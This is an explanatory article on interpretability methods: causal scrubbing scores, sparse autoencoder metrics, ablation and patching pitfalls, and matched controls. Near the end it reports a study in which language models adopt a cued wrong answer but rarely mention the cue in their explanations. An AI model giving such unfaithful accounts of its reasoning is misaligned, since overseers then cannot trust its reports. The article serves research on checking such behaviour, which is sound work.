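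Under the hypothesis, head 0.0, the first head in the first layer, computes the proportion at every position, and the first two MLPs turn the proportions into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the count result to the position where the network gives its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the horizon test.

The loss on a sequence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The team converted the average loss after scrubbing into a percentage called loss recovered:

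loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_intact)

The intact network has a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the correct labels among the sequences raises it to 4.30. A scrubbed loss of 0.52 therefore counts as (4.30 − 0.52) / 4.30, or 88%.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
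| 2. As 1, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first parenthesis is an opening one | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| 3. As 2, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 87% | 88% |
| 4. As 3, with a formula for head 0.0's output | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| 5. As 2, but head 2.1 combines slightly adjusted horizon results from each position | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| 6. Hypotheses 4 and 5 together | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |

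Hypothesis 1 leaves out the check on the first parenthesis, but the team said no one could have told from its 88% score that it needed improving.

For hypothesis 3, the team also ran a control. They fed heads 1.0 and 2.0 the output that head 0.0 gives on a random sequence, as if head 0.0 didn't matter to them. This still recovered 84%, so the residual for the claimed role of head 0.0 is 4 points. (It may be nearer 3, since a loss of 0.55 works out at 87%.)

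The control removed only what head 0.0 contributes through heads 1.0 and 2.0, so this result doesn't mean that the network hardly needs head 0.0. Head 2.1 kept its normal input throughout, including whatever it gets from head 0.0, and the horizon test catches many unbalanced sequences by itself. For example, any sequence with too many opening parentheses fails both tests.

Hypothesis 2 is a better comparison. It left the inputs to those two heads alone and recovered 93%, so about 9 points could be gained over the control. The claimed role of head 0.0 gained 4 of them. The other 5 were lost to whatever hypothesis 3 leaves out or gets wrong. The team suspected that head 1.1 accounted for part of this loss, because it seemed to pass some horizon failures on to head 2.0.

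Even the 4 points are weak evidence about what head 0.0 computes. Hypothesis 3 let the program swap the head's output between any two sequences with the same result on the count and first-parenthesis checks. A positive residual shows that the output carries information related to that result. A head that computed something correlated with the proportion could also produce a positive residual. The evidence that the head computes the proportion itself came mostly from the team examining its attention and outputs.

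### A constant guess recovers 87%

Imagine a program that ignores the parentheses and always gives a 26% probability that the sequence is balanced. Its average loss is

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.57

The constant guess scores 87% recovered on the scale above, 15 points higher than the most detailed hypothesis. It also scores higher than hypothesis 5 and the control for head 0.0.

It scores so well because the zero point of the scale is very bad. The network stays just as confident when the labels are shuffled, but it is then wrong on 39% of sequences. Each mistake adds about 11 units of loss, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of roughly one in 60,000. Someone who knew nothing about a sequence would never be that confident.

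Redwood Research made this choice because the team wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, and the least informative explanation is that its guesses are unrelated to the input. The team also warned that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

If the constant guess is the zero point instead, hypothesis 2 falls from 93% to 48%, and hypotheses 1, 3 and 4 fall from 88% to between 4% and 9%. Hypothesis 6, the most detailed, falls from 72% to −113%, which means it does worse than the constant guess. The ranking stays the same because both scales are linear functions of the same losses.

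Differences in loss are 7.5 times as large on the new scale, so the residual for head 0.0 rises from 4 points to 30. The 9 points available become 68, and the head's claimed role still accounts for about four ninths of them. This fraction is more informative than the residual alone because it doesn't depend on the zero point, although it does depend on which control and which better hypothesis the researcher compares.

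After publication, a member of the Redwood team pointed out the problem with the constant guess and said the original table should probably have included it. The same person also defended the results. Scrubbing leaves the network very confident, even when it is wrong, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The commenter expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess if its outputs were rescaled to make its confidence match its accuracy.

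The accuracy figures support this reply. Under hypothesis 6 the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right only 74% of the time. If we keep only the network's yes-or-no answers and attach the best-fitting probability to each, the loss is at most about 0.47, whichever kind of mistake is more common. That is better than the constant guess's 0.57, so the scrubbed network has kept some information about the sequences. But if the constant guess counts as zero recovery, a loss of 0.47 is only 18% recovered, far below the 72% in the table.

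### Other scales with a generous zero

Researchers also use loss recovered to evaluate sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations at a given layer as combinations of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers put the rewritten activations back into the model and measure the loss. A score of zero usually means the loss is as high as when all the activations at that layer are set to zero, as in the formula in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025).

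That zero point is also very lenient. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) argues that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score. The paper's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. But GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations was only as good at predicting text as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, which is the same loss expressed on a different scale.

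Scores this close to the maximum also make it hard to tell autoencoders apart. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores between 0.979 and 0.997 for a set of autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens, although the average number of features active at once ranged from 107 to 1,924. One trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.995. The extra data may have made little difference to the model's predictions, but a moderate difference would not show on a scale where nearly every autoencoder scores 0.98 or more.

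The same thing happens when the score measures activations instead of loss. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large values put most of the variation in the activations along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, so an autoencoder that reproduced only that direction would score about 99.9%. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

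In all these cases, a different zero point changes how good a score looks but not which explanation scores highest. But the ranking can change when the baseline is part of the intervention. Some tests of explanations for image classifiers replace the pixels that an explanation marks as important with a fixed value, such as black, and measure how the classifier's output changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of replacement value strongly affects both the scores and the ranking of the methods it tested.

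### Why the shares need not add up

A component can have a residual of zero and still contribute to the network's accuracy. Suppose the film-review classifier contains both a reversing head and a phrase table, and either one is enough for 90% accuracy. With neither, the network falls back on counting words and gets 55%.

| Parts left in the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word counting only | 55% |
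| Word counting and the reversing head | 90% |
| Word counting and the phrase table | 90% |
| All three | 90% |

Removing either the head or the table alone changes nothing, so each has a residual of zero. Removing both lowers performance by 35 points. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole effect. If the researcher instead started from word counting and added each part separately, each would seem to add 35 points, for a total of 70.

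Both sets of numbers are correct. One measures what the network loses without the head, and the other measures what the head adds to word counting. Averaging them would give each part 17.5 points, for a total of 35, but no single removal in this example changes the accuracy by 17.5 points.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and contrasts it with an AND gate, where the effect needs every part. If one head had to detect the negation and another had to reverse the sentiment, removing either would eliminate all 35 points, and the two shares would add up to twice the effect. In the paper's experiments on language models, OR gates typically linked backup routes for the same function, and AND gates often linked different functions that were all necessary.

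*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains the missing share. It proves that the effect of corrupting one component in an otherwise normal run is the sum of what the component contributes alone and an interaction term. The interaction term measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the invented classifier, the head contributes 35 points alone and the interaction is −35, so the measured effect is zero.

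GPT-2 small provides an example of this. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name, and backup heads take over if those heads are disabled. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that negative interactions hide the backup heads from tests of one component at a time. They also corrupted all 144 of the model's attention heads at once, which reduced its preference for the right name by 3.68 units. Corrupting only the 26 heads in the known circuit reduced it by about 4.7. By subtraction, the other 118 heads have a share of about −1, so corrupting them as well undoes some of the damage.

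Redundancy can also be partial. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features from Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. If removing each feature alone had an effect of 10 units, removing two together would have an effect of about 15, and removing three about 18.

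The parentheses study has a less obvious example, in which the errors in the two halves of the full hypothesis make each other worse. The halves have losses of 0.53 and 0.68, and both build on hypothesis 2, which has a loss of 0.30. If their additional claims increased the loss independently, the combined loss would be about 0.30 + 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.91. The actual loss is 1.22, a third higher. The team noted that the losses for the two halves roughly add up to this figure (0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21), but that sum counts the loss from hypothesis 2 twice.

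A large residual can also mislead. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders reproduced the one dominant direction with a group of features whose components in other directions cancelled out. Removing one feature destroyed the cancellation and could do a lot of damage, which made the feature look important. But when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match. Much of the damage seems to result from how that particular autoencoder divided up the direction, so it is little evidence about GPT-2 itself.

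### Shlegeris on what the numbers mean

A few months after Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, Buck Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret its scores. He said of numbers like 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation with such a score might be mostly right and miss some minor factors, or it might be basically wrong. He thought it plausible that the explanations were already good enough for use in AI safety, but also that they were too incomplete to be worth anything.

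Shlegeris added that a score of 95% would have made him sympathetic to the view that an explanation was basically correct. For the parentheses network, a score of 95% on the shuffled-label scale corresponds to a loss of about 0.22. The same loss scores 62% if 0% is set at the loss of a constant guess.

He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart cases in which it uses different mechanisms. Researchers could still use loss recovered to search for explanations, much as developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by whether their answers are useful. For the film-review classifier, someone who believed the network used a reversing head could write reviews that this explanation predicts it will get wrong, then check whether it does. If the network used a phrase table instead, many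 of those predictions would probably be wrong.

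## What removing or replacing a component shows

Researchers who want to attribute a residual to a particular component usually ablate or patch that component, because the residual alone doesn't show which part of the network produced it.

### The ablation argument

Suppose the film-review researcher removes the head that supposedly reverses sentiment, and then removes other heads at random for comparison. The argument for the head might go like this:

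1. Without the head, accuracy on the negated reviews falls from 90% to 60%.
2. Without a randomly chosen head, accuracy falls only to 88%.
3. So the head matters more to these reviews than an arbitrary head does.
4. So the head reverses the sentiment of negated words.

The first two statements support the third. They rule out the shortcut explanation that removing any head would cause the same fall, simply because the network lost a part it was trained with. The fourth statement doesn't follow. A network that looks up "not good" in a phrase table also needs a head to carry information about "not" to the position of "good". Without that head, it would also revert to something like word counting. If removing the head does the same damage under both mechanisms, the odds between them stay at 2.5 to 1.

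The gap between the effects of removing or replacing selected components and random ones varies widely across experiments. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four selected heads cut its accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer made no difference. The gap was much narrower in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), where overwriting the 1% of units selected for each grammatical contrast lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average and overwriting random units lowered it by 5.82%. Generic damage could therefore account for about three quarters of the effect.

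### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

To remove a head, a researcher has to put something in place of its output, and the result depends on what. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on an input x into two parts:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resampling ablation replaces δ(x) with the value from another input.

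Suppose the film-review head writes 6 when there is a negation and 4 when there is none, and the two cases are equally common.

| Ablation | What later layers receive | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the network work with nothing from this head? |
| Mean | 5 | How well does it work if the head's output is the same for every review? |
| Resampling | 4 or 6, at random | How well does it work if the head's output comes from an unrelated review? |

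If later layers rely on always receiving at least 4, zero ablation will cause damage unrelated to negation. Mean ablation avoids most of this damage, although it supplies a 5, which the head never writes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that Chan and colleagues favoured resampling because zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations that can occur. But resampling also has a drawback. In this example, it makes the head's output wrong for half the reviews, so later layers receive false information instead of none.

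The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most when a component's average output is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement* compared the damage from the two methods across grammatical contrasts. In five models with average activations close to zero, the two kinds of damage were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. A GPT-2 result that rests on zero ablation alone therefore needs checking with another method.

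### Necessity, sufficiency and function

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if restoring that component alone brings the behaviour back in a run that had lost it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows how a component can meet one of these conditions without the other, using an example in which components A and B both feed into C.

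Suppose a network's output depends on component C, which is active only when components A and B are both active, as in an AND gate. Corrupting any of the three breaks the output, so a test of necessity identifies them all. If all three are corrupted, restoring A or B alone doesn't repair the output, but restoring C does, so a test of sufficiency identifies only C. If C needs only one of A and B, as in an OR gate, the test of necessity identifies only C and the test of sufficiency identifies all three. A researcher who runs only one kind of test can therefore miss A and B.

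Removing or replacing a component can show that it affects a network's output, but not what it computes. Suppose that removing one attention head from a film-review classifier ruins the classifier's handling of negation, and that copying the head's output from a run on "not good" into a run on "very good" makes the verdict unfavourable. The head is then both necessary and sufficient under these tests. But a head that only passed on the word "not", for a lookup table of phrases to use later, would give the same two results.

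*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls zero ablation a clear test of whether a component is necessary. *Thinking Sparks!* makes a weaker claim, treating a large effect only as evidence that the component is necessary under complete removal. The weaker claim is safer because ablating a component also changes what the rest of the network does.

### How other components compensate

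Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared what a head contributes with what the model loses without it. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds, by itself, to the model's score for the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in the later layers. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after an ablation.

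Some self-repair comes from rescaling. Before producing its output, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor increases the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

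They thought the rest was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. On their account, some later components always counteract an earlier one, and ablating the earlier one simply removes what they were counteracting. For example, suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct answer's score and a later neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds. Together they contribute 0.6. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.6. A researcher who expected it to fall by 1.0 would infer a repair of 0.4, although the neuron is following the same rule as before.

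Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. They varied the signal in one or two key neurons, using a scale λ on which +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. If a later component E responds in proportion, its contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A component that switches on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, which makes them counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses at values in between fairly well. These components all have weights that favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in a model.

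The same scale shows why different ablations are hard to compare. Zero and mean ablation each set λ to a value that depends on the data. Resampling should set λ near −1 if the other statement has the opposite truth value, and near +1 if it has the same truth value, which means no change.

Most evidence for backup components consists of two measurements, before and after an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that when GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name, a backup head's contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main heads were removed. The head could have switched on, or the main heads could have been limiting its contribution all along. Two measurements can't distinguish these explanations, because a straight line fits any two points. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more gradual change in Pythia-410M, another language model. As the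 researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying did less, until the suppression had almost vanished.

Whichever account is right, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing in the intact network.

### Huang's test on GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked a large ablation effect unusually carefully. Huang gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, four random words, a full stop and the first three words again. The task was to predict the fourth word. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 examples, selected the five whose removal did the most harm, and then measured their effects on 100 new examples.

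An ordinary-looking piece of code would have selected the wrong attention heads. Each layer joins its heads' outputs end to end, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, a program has to zero that head's positions before the mixing. Huang audited an existing program that zeroed the same positions after the mixing, which deletes part of every head's contribution. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap.

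Huang measured the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, in units called nats. With the correct code, removing one of the five selected heads lowered this by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The probability of the right answer therefore typically fell by about a third, compared with 3%. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the selected set, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 sets. Removing heads from the same layers as the selected ones had only a slightly larger effect than removing random heads, at 0.051 nats. Huang's data therefore rule out the explanation that removing any heads would have the same effect.

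The heads might still do a job that many tasks need. Huang removed the same heads while the model answered simple addition questions, and subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). Removing the selected heads damaged copying by 0.412 nats, so it damaged addition by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much. In a larger rerun, planned in advance with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). So Huang's experiments did not establish that the heads are specific to copying.

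The heads' positions give a further reason for doubt. Three of the five are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on information from an earlier layer. These three might prepare information used later by induction heads or by almost every task. Huang doesn't claim that they compute induction.

DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, gave a clearer result. The difference between the tasks was 0.492 nats for its five selected heads and 0.023 nats for random heads (p = 0.001). This is good evidence that copying depends on those heads more than addition does, but it doesn't show what the heads compute.

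### Floor and ceiling effects

Huang used log-probability because accuracy would have hidden much of the damage. GPT-2 small got none of the addition questions right, so its accuracy couldn't fall any further. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, but an ablation could lower the probability of the right word from 90% to 60% without changing any answers.

Measuring accuracy could also have made the heads look specific to copying. If addition accuracy is already as low as it can go, removing the heads can damage both tasks but lower accuracy only on copying.

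Ablations that all do severe damage can hide differences in how much components matter. If removing either of two circuits takes accuracy on a task to nearly zero, the circuits will look equally important to the task, even if one is much more closely involved.

### Components that many tasks need

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity on a larger scale. They used five models with two to four billion parameters each and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name-completion task and science questions. They estimated how much patching each component would change the answer, using two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

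For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components they kept in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they removed the same number of random components of the same types from outside the circuit. They ran the whole procedure twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons.

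| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points of accuracy | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

On five of the six tasks, removing the task's circuit of heads and blocks did clearly more harm than removing random components. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm. The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average fall from removing one of the other five. Results under mean ablation were similar, with specificity gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

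The small gaps could partly be a floor effect, but the circuits also overlapped heavily, and that overlap doesn't depend on accuracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. A researcher who studied only addition could have found these blocks, shown that they mattered more than random ones, and described them as part of an addition mechanism. Addition also has some components of its own. Removing the components that were in addition's circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

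The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example, so they account for little of what the model does on any one input.

Li and Subramani point out that models may work by sharing general operations across many tasks. In that case, the shared blocks do contribute to addition, but "performs addition" is the wrong description of their function.

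### A patch that works by the wrong route

Replacing an activation, or patching it, lets a researcher predict a particular new answer, so it seems more informative than removing the activation. But a patch can produce that answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) makes this argument about patches that change activations along only one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three numbers.

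Suppose a model has the internal state (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and its output is the second number plus the third. The output is then 1 on A and 0 on B. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant here, because it is 0 on both inputs. The difference in output therefore comes only from the third.

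A researcher now patches the state on B towards the state on A, along the direction (1, 1, 0):

1. The difference between the states is (2, 0, 1).
2. The part of this difference that lies along (1, 1, 0) is [(2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (1² + 1²)] × (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0).
3. Adding it to (0, 0, 0) gives the state (1, 1, 0).
4. The output is 1 + 0 = 1, as on input A.

The patch works, so the researcher may conclude that the model uses the direction (1, 1, 0) to tell the inputs apart. In fact the patch took information from the first number, which the output ignores, and wrote it into the second, which is normally dormant. The third number never changed. Patching the numbers separately reveals the mistake:

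| Patch from A into B | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First number only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

### The dispute over dormant routes

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that dormant routes should be common in practice, but that patching along a direction can still be useful. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended such patches in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the predicted answers. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across many neurons.

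Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion can reject correct directions. The test splits a direction into an inactive part, which doesn't affect the output of the next set of weights, and an active part, which does. The direction is suspect if patching along the active part alone has a much smaller effect than patching along the whole direction. In their counterexample, a network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, since the second is 0 for every input. Patching the third number from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives the correct output, 5. Patching along the active part alone gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

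The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) does better on this test, with an output of 2.6. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescaled the readable part to length one. With that rescaling, both directions give 5 and pass. Neither version of the test can distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in this network.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. In the name-completion task, the patches that Makelov and colleagues made in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues reached about 70% by patching the residual stream, and interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues relied on how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the original name. By that measure, lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as an effect of about 50%, although the model still gives the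 same answer.

These are good reasons to doubt that the 2023 experiments found dormant routes in real models. But the three-number example still shows that a patch can succeed without revealing the model's normal mechanism, however rare such cases are. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of patch move activations outside their natural distribution. They argue that whether this is harmful depends on the claim being made. A dormant route is not a problem for someone who only wants to change the output, but it is a problem for someone who wants to explain what the model does on ordinary inputs.

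*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) has the best evidence so far on how often interventions succeed through dormant routes. Liu and Chen planted hidden routes in four language models and designed them to be inactive on every test prompt. They then trained distributed alignment search on these models to change the choice between "he" and "she". For three of the four kinds of route, 81% to 100% of the successes depended mainly on the planted routes. So the training does find dormant routes if they exist.

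In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons working outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had prevented the search from using the direction the model normally uses. They describe these cases as candidate dormant routes. Their check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia therefore don't rule out dormant routes of that kind.

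## Choosing a control that could defeat the claim

Many of the experiments above compared selected heads with random ones. Outperforming a random head is weak evidence for a mechanism, because the random head differs from the selected one in several ways. It may belong to another layer, write smaller values, or matter less to the network's behavior overall.

Suppose the film-review researcher looks for a direction in the classifier's activations that records whether a sentiment word is negated. The researcher fits the direction to phrases labelled "negated" or "not negated" and erases it from the activations. Accuracy on the negated reviews falls by 20 points. The researcher then erases three other directions for comparison:

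| Control direction | Fall in accuracy | Real fall minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2 | 18 |
| Random, but drawn to resemble the network's activations | 6 | 14 |
| Fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels | 15 | 5 |

A completely random direction mostly points where the activations hardly vary, so erasing it changes very little. The second control removes this difference in variation. The third also removes any advantage from the fitting procedure, which might pick out directions that matter to the network regardless of the labels. In this invented case, 15 of the 20 points have nothing to do with negation, but a researcher who used only the first control would have attributed 18 of them to negation.

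A matched control is a comparison intervention that resembles the real one in every relevant respect except the one the claim is about. The effect that supports the claim is then

effect(real) − effect(control)

This is a positive residual, so a good control leaves as few other differences between the two interventions as possible.

### A cue that changes the answer

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used matched controls to study how language models explain their own answers. A model explaining an answer it has already given might draw on whatever caused the answer, or it might make up a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

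The study created a known cause by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, three models gave that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue. In their explanations, the models attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. This doesn't settle the question, because a model could use the cue without mentioning it.

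The study therefore intervened on the activations. It showed each model the question, the cue and an answer that agreed with the cue, and asked why the model had chosen that answer. The answer was fixed, so an intervention could affect only the explanation. The study measured how far each intervention shifted the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. A score of 1 is the shift produced by changing the cue so that the expert names a different wrong option.

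In one experiment, patching activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained gave a shift of 0.194, but patching from a run in which the expert had named a different option gave 0.189. Nearly all of the effect was therefore independent of which option the cue named, so the first shift alone could not show that the explanation uses the cue. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to a misalignment that had put activations at the wrong tokens. With the alignment corrected, the difference between the two patches was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

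### Scrambled labels

The study's main test looked for directions that represent which option the cue names. It treated each activation as the sum of a part that depends on the question, a part that depends on the option named, and noise. Subtracting the activations for two cues on the same question cancels the first part:

h(cue names B) − h(cue names A) = effect of B − effect of A + noise

The study used many such differences to estimate the effect of each option, and these estimates gave a direction for each pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimates accounted for 95% of the variation in the differences on held-out questions (R² = 0.95), so the activations clearly encoded which option the expert had named.

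To test whether the explanation used this information, the study erased the direction and compared the result with two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the variances and correlations of the network's activations. The other was a direction fitted by the same procedure after the option labels had been scrambled separately for each question. The study drew each control with three random seeds.

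| Seed | Cue direction | Random direction | Scrambled labels | Cue minus random | Cue minus scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0028 | −0.0010 | 0.0018 | 0.0038 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.0028 | −0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0032 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.0028 | −0.0007 | 0.0017 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |

(Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

The cue direction had a larger effect than the random direction with all three seeds, and each time the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. If the random direction had been the only control, the study could have reported that the explanation uses the cue. But the directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The criterion set in advance required a control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the confidence interval, so the result failed.

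Some of the effect may still be specific to the cue. The interval for the cue direction's advantage over the scrambled one excluded zero with two of the three seeds, and the limit of one half is a convention. If the whole advantage is real, it is about 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue.

The scrambled control may also be too strict. The fitting procedure builds every direction from differences between activations under two cues, and scrambling the labels only changes how it combines those differences. A scrambled direction therefore still points into the part of the activation space that the cue affects, and erasing it could remove some information about the cue. The control would then reproduce part of the effect because it still contains some of the cue information it was supposed to lack. The control is also imperfect because, as Eftekharizadeh notes, scrambling produces three to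 four times as many distinct pairs of options as the real data contain.

### Comparing the size of the edits

Erasing two directions of the same length can change an activation by very different amounts. Suppose an activation is (3, 4). Erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 3 units. Erasing (0.8, −0.6), which also has length one, removes nothing, because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

The study therefore measured the size of each intervention's edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit for scrambled labels was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the edit for the cue direction, so edit size doesn't explain why the scrambled directions did so well. Edits for the random directions were about 1.9 times as large as the cue's but had less effect.

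The same audit cast doubt on the only result that passed. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the study replaced the activation's component along the cue direction with the value it has under the other cue. The effect was 0.00047, about 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue. Scrambled directions reproduced 16% to 23% of the edit's effect and random ones 1% to 4%, so the result met the study's criterion with every seed. But the edit along the cue direction was roughly three times as large as the scrambled edits and twelve times as large as the random ones.

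If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, scrambled edits as large as the real one would have reproduced about 40% to 65% of the effect, which is around the limit. Eftekharizadeh did not rescale for edit size and reported both the pass and the imbalance. Some imbalance is probably unavoidable with this kind of replacement, because the size of the edit is how much the activation changes along the direction when the cue changes, and the study had fitted the cue direction to those changes.

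The passing result could have another cause. When the expert names a different option, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer the model has to explain, so the model's explanation might depend on this agreement rather than on which option the expert named.

### Passing and failing

Eftekharizadeh treats passing the control as necessary but not sufficient for establishing a claim, since the edits must also be comparable and the experiment must vary only what the claim is about. A claim that fails is "not established", but it could still be true. The study edited only one direction at one token, in an early layer chosen because the cue was easiest to read there, and the explanation may use the cue somewhere else.

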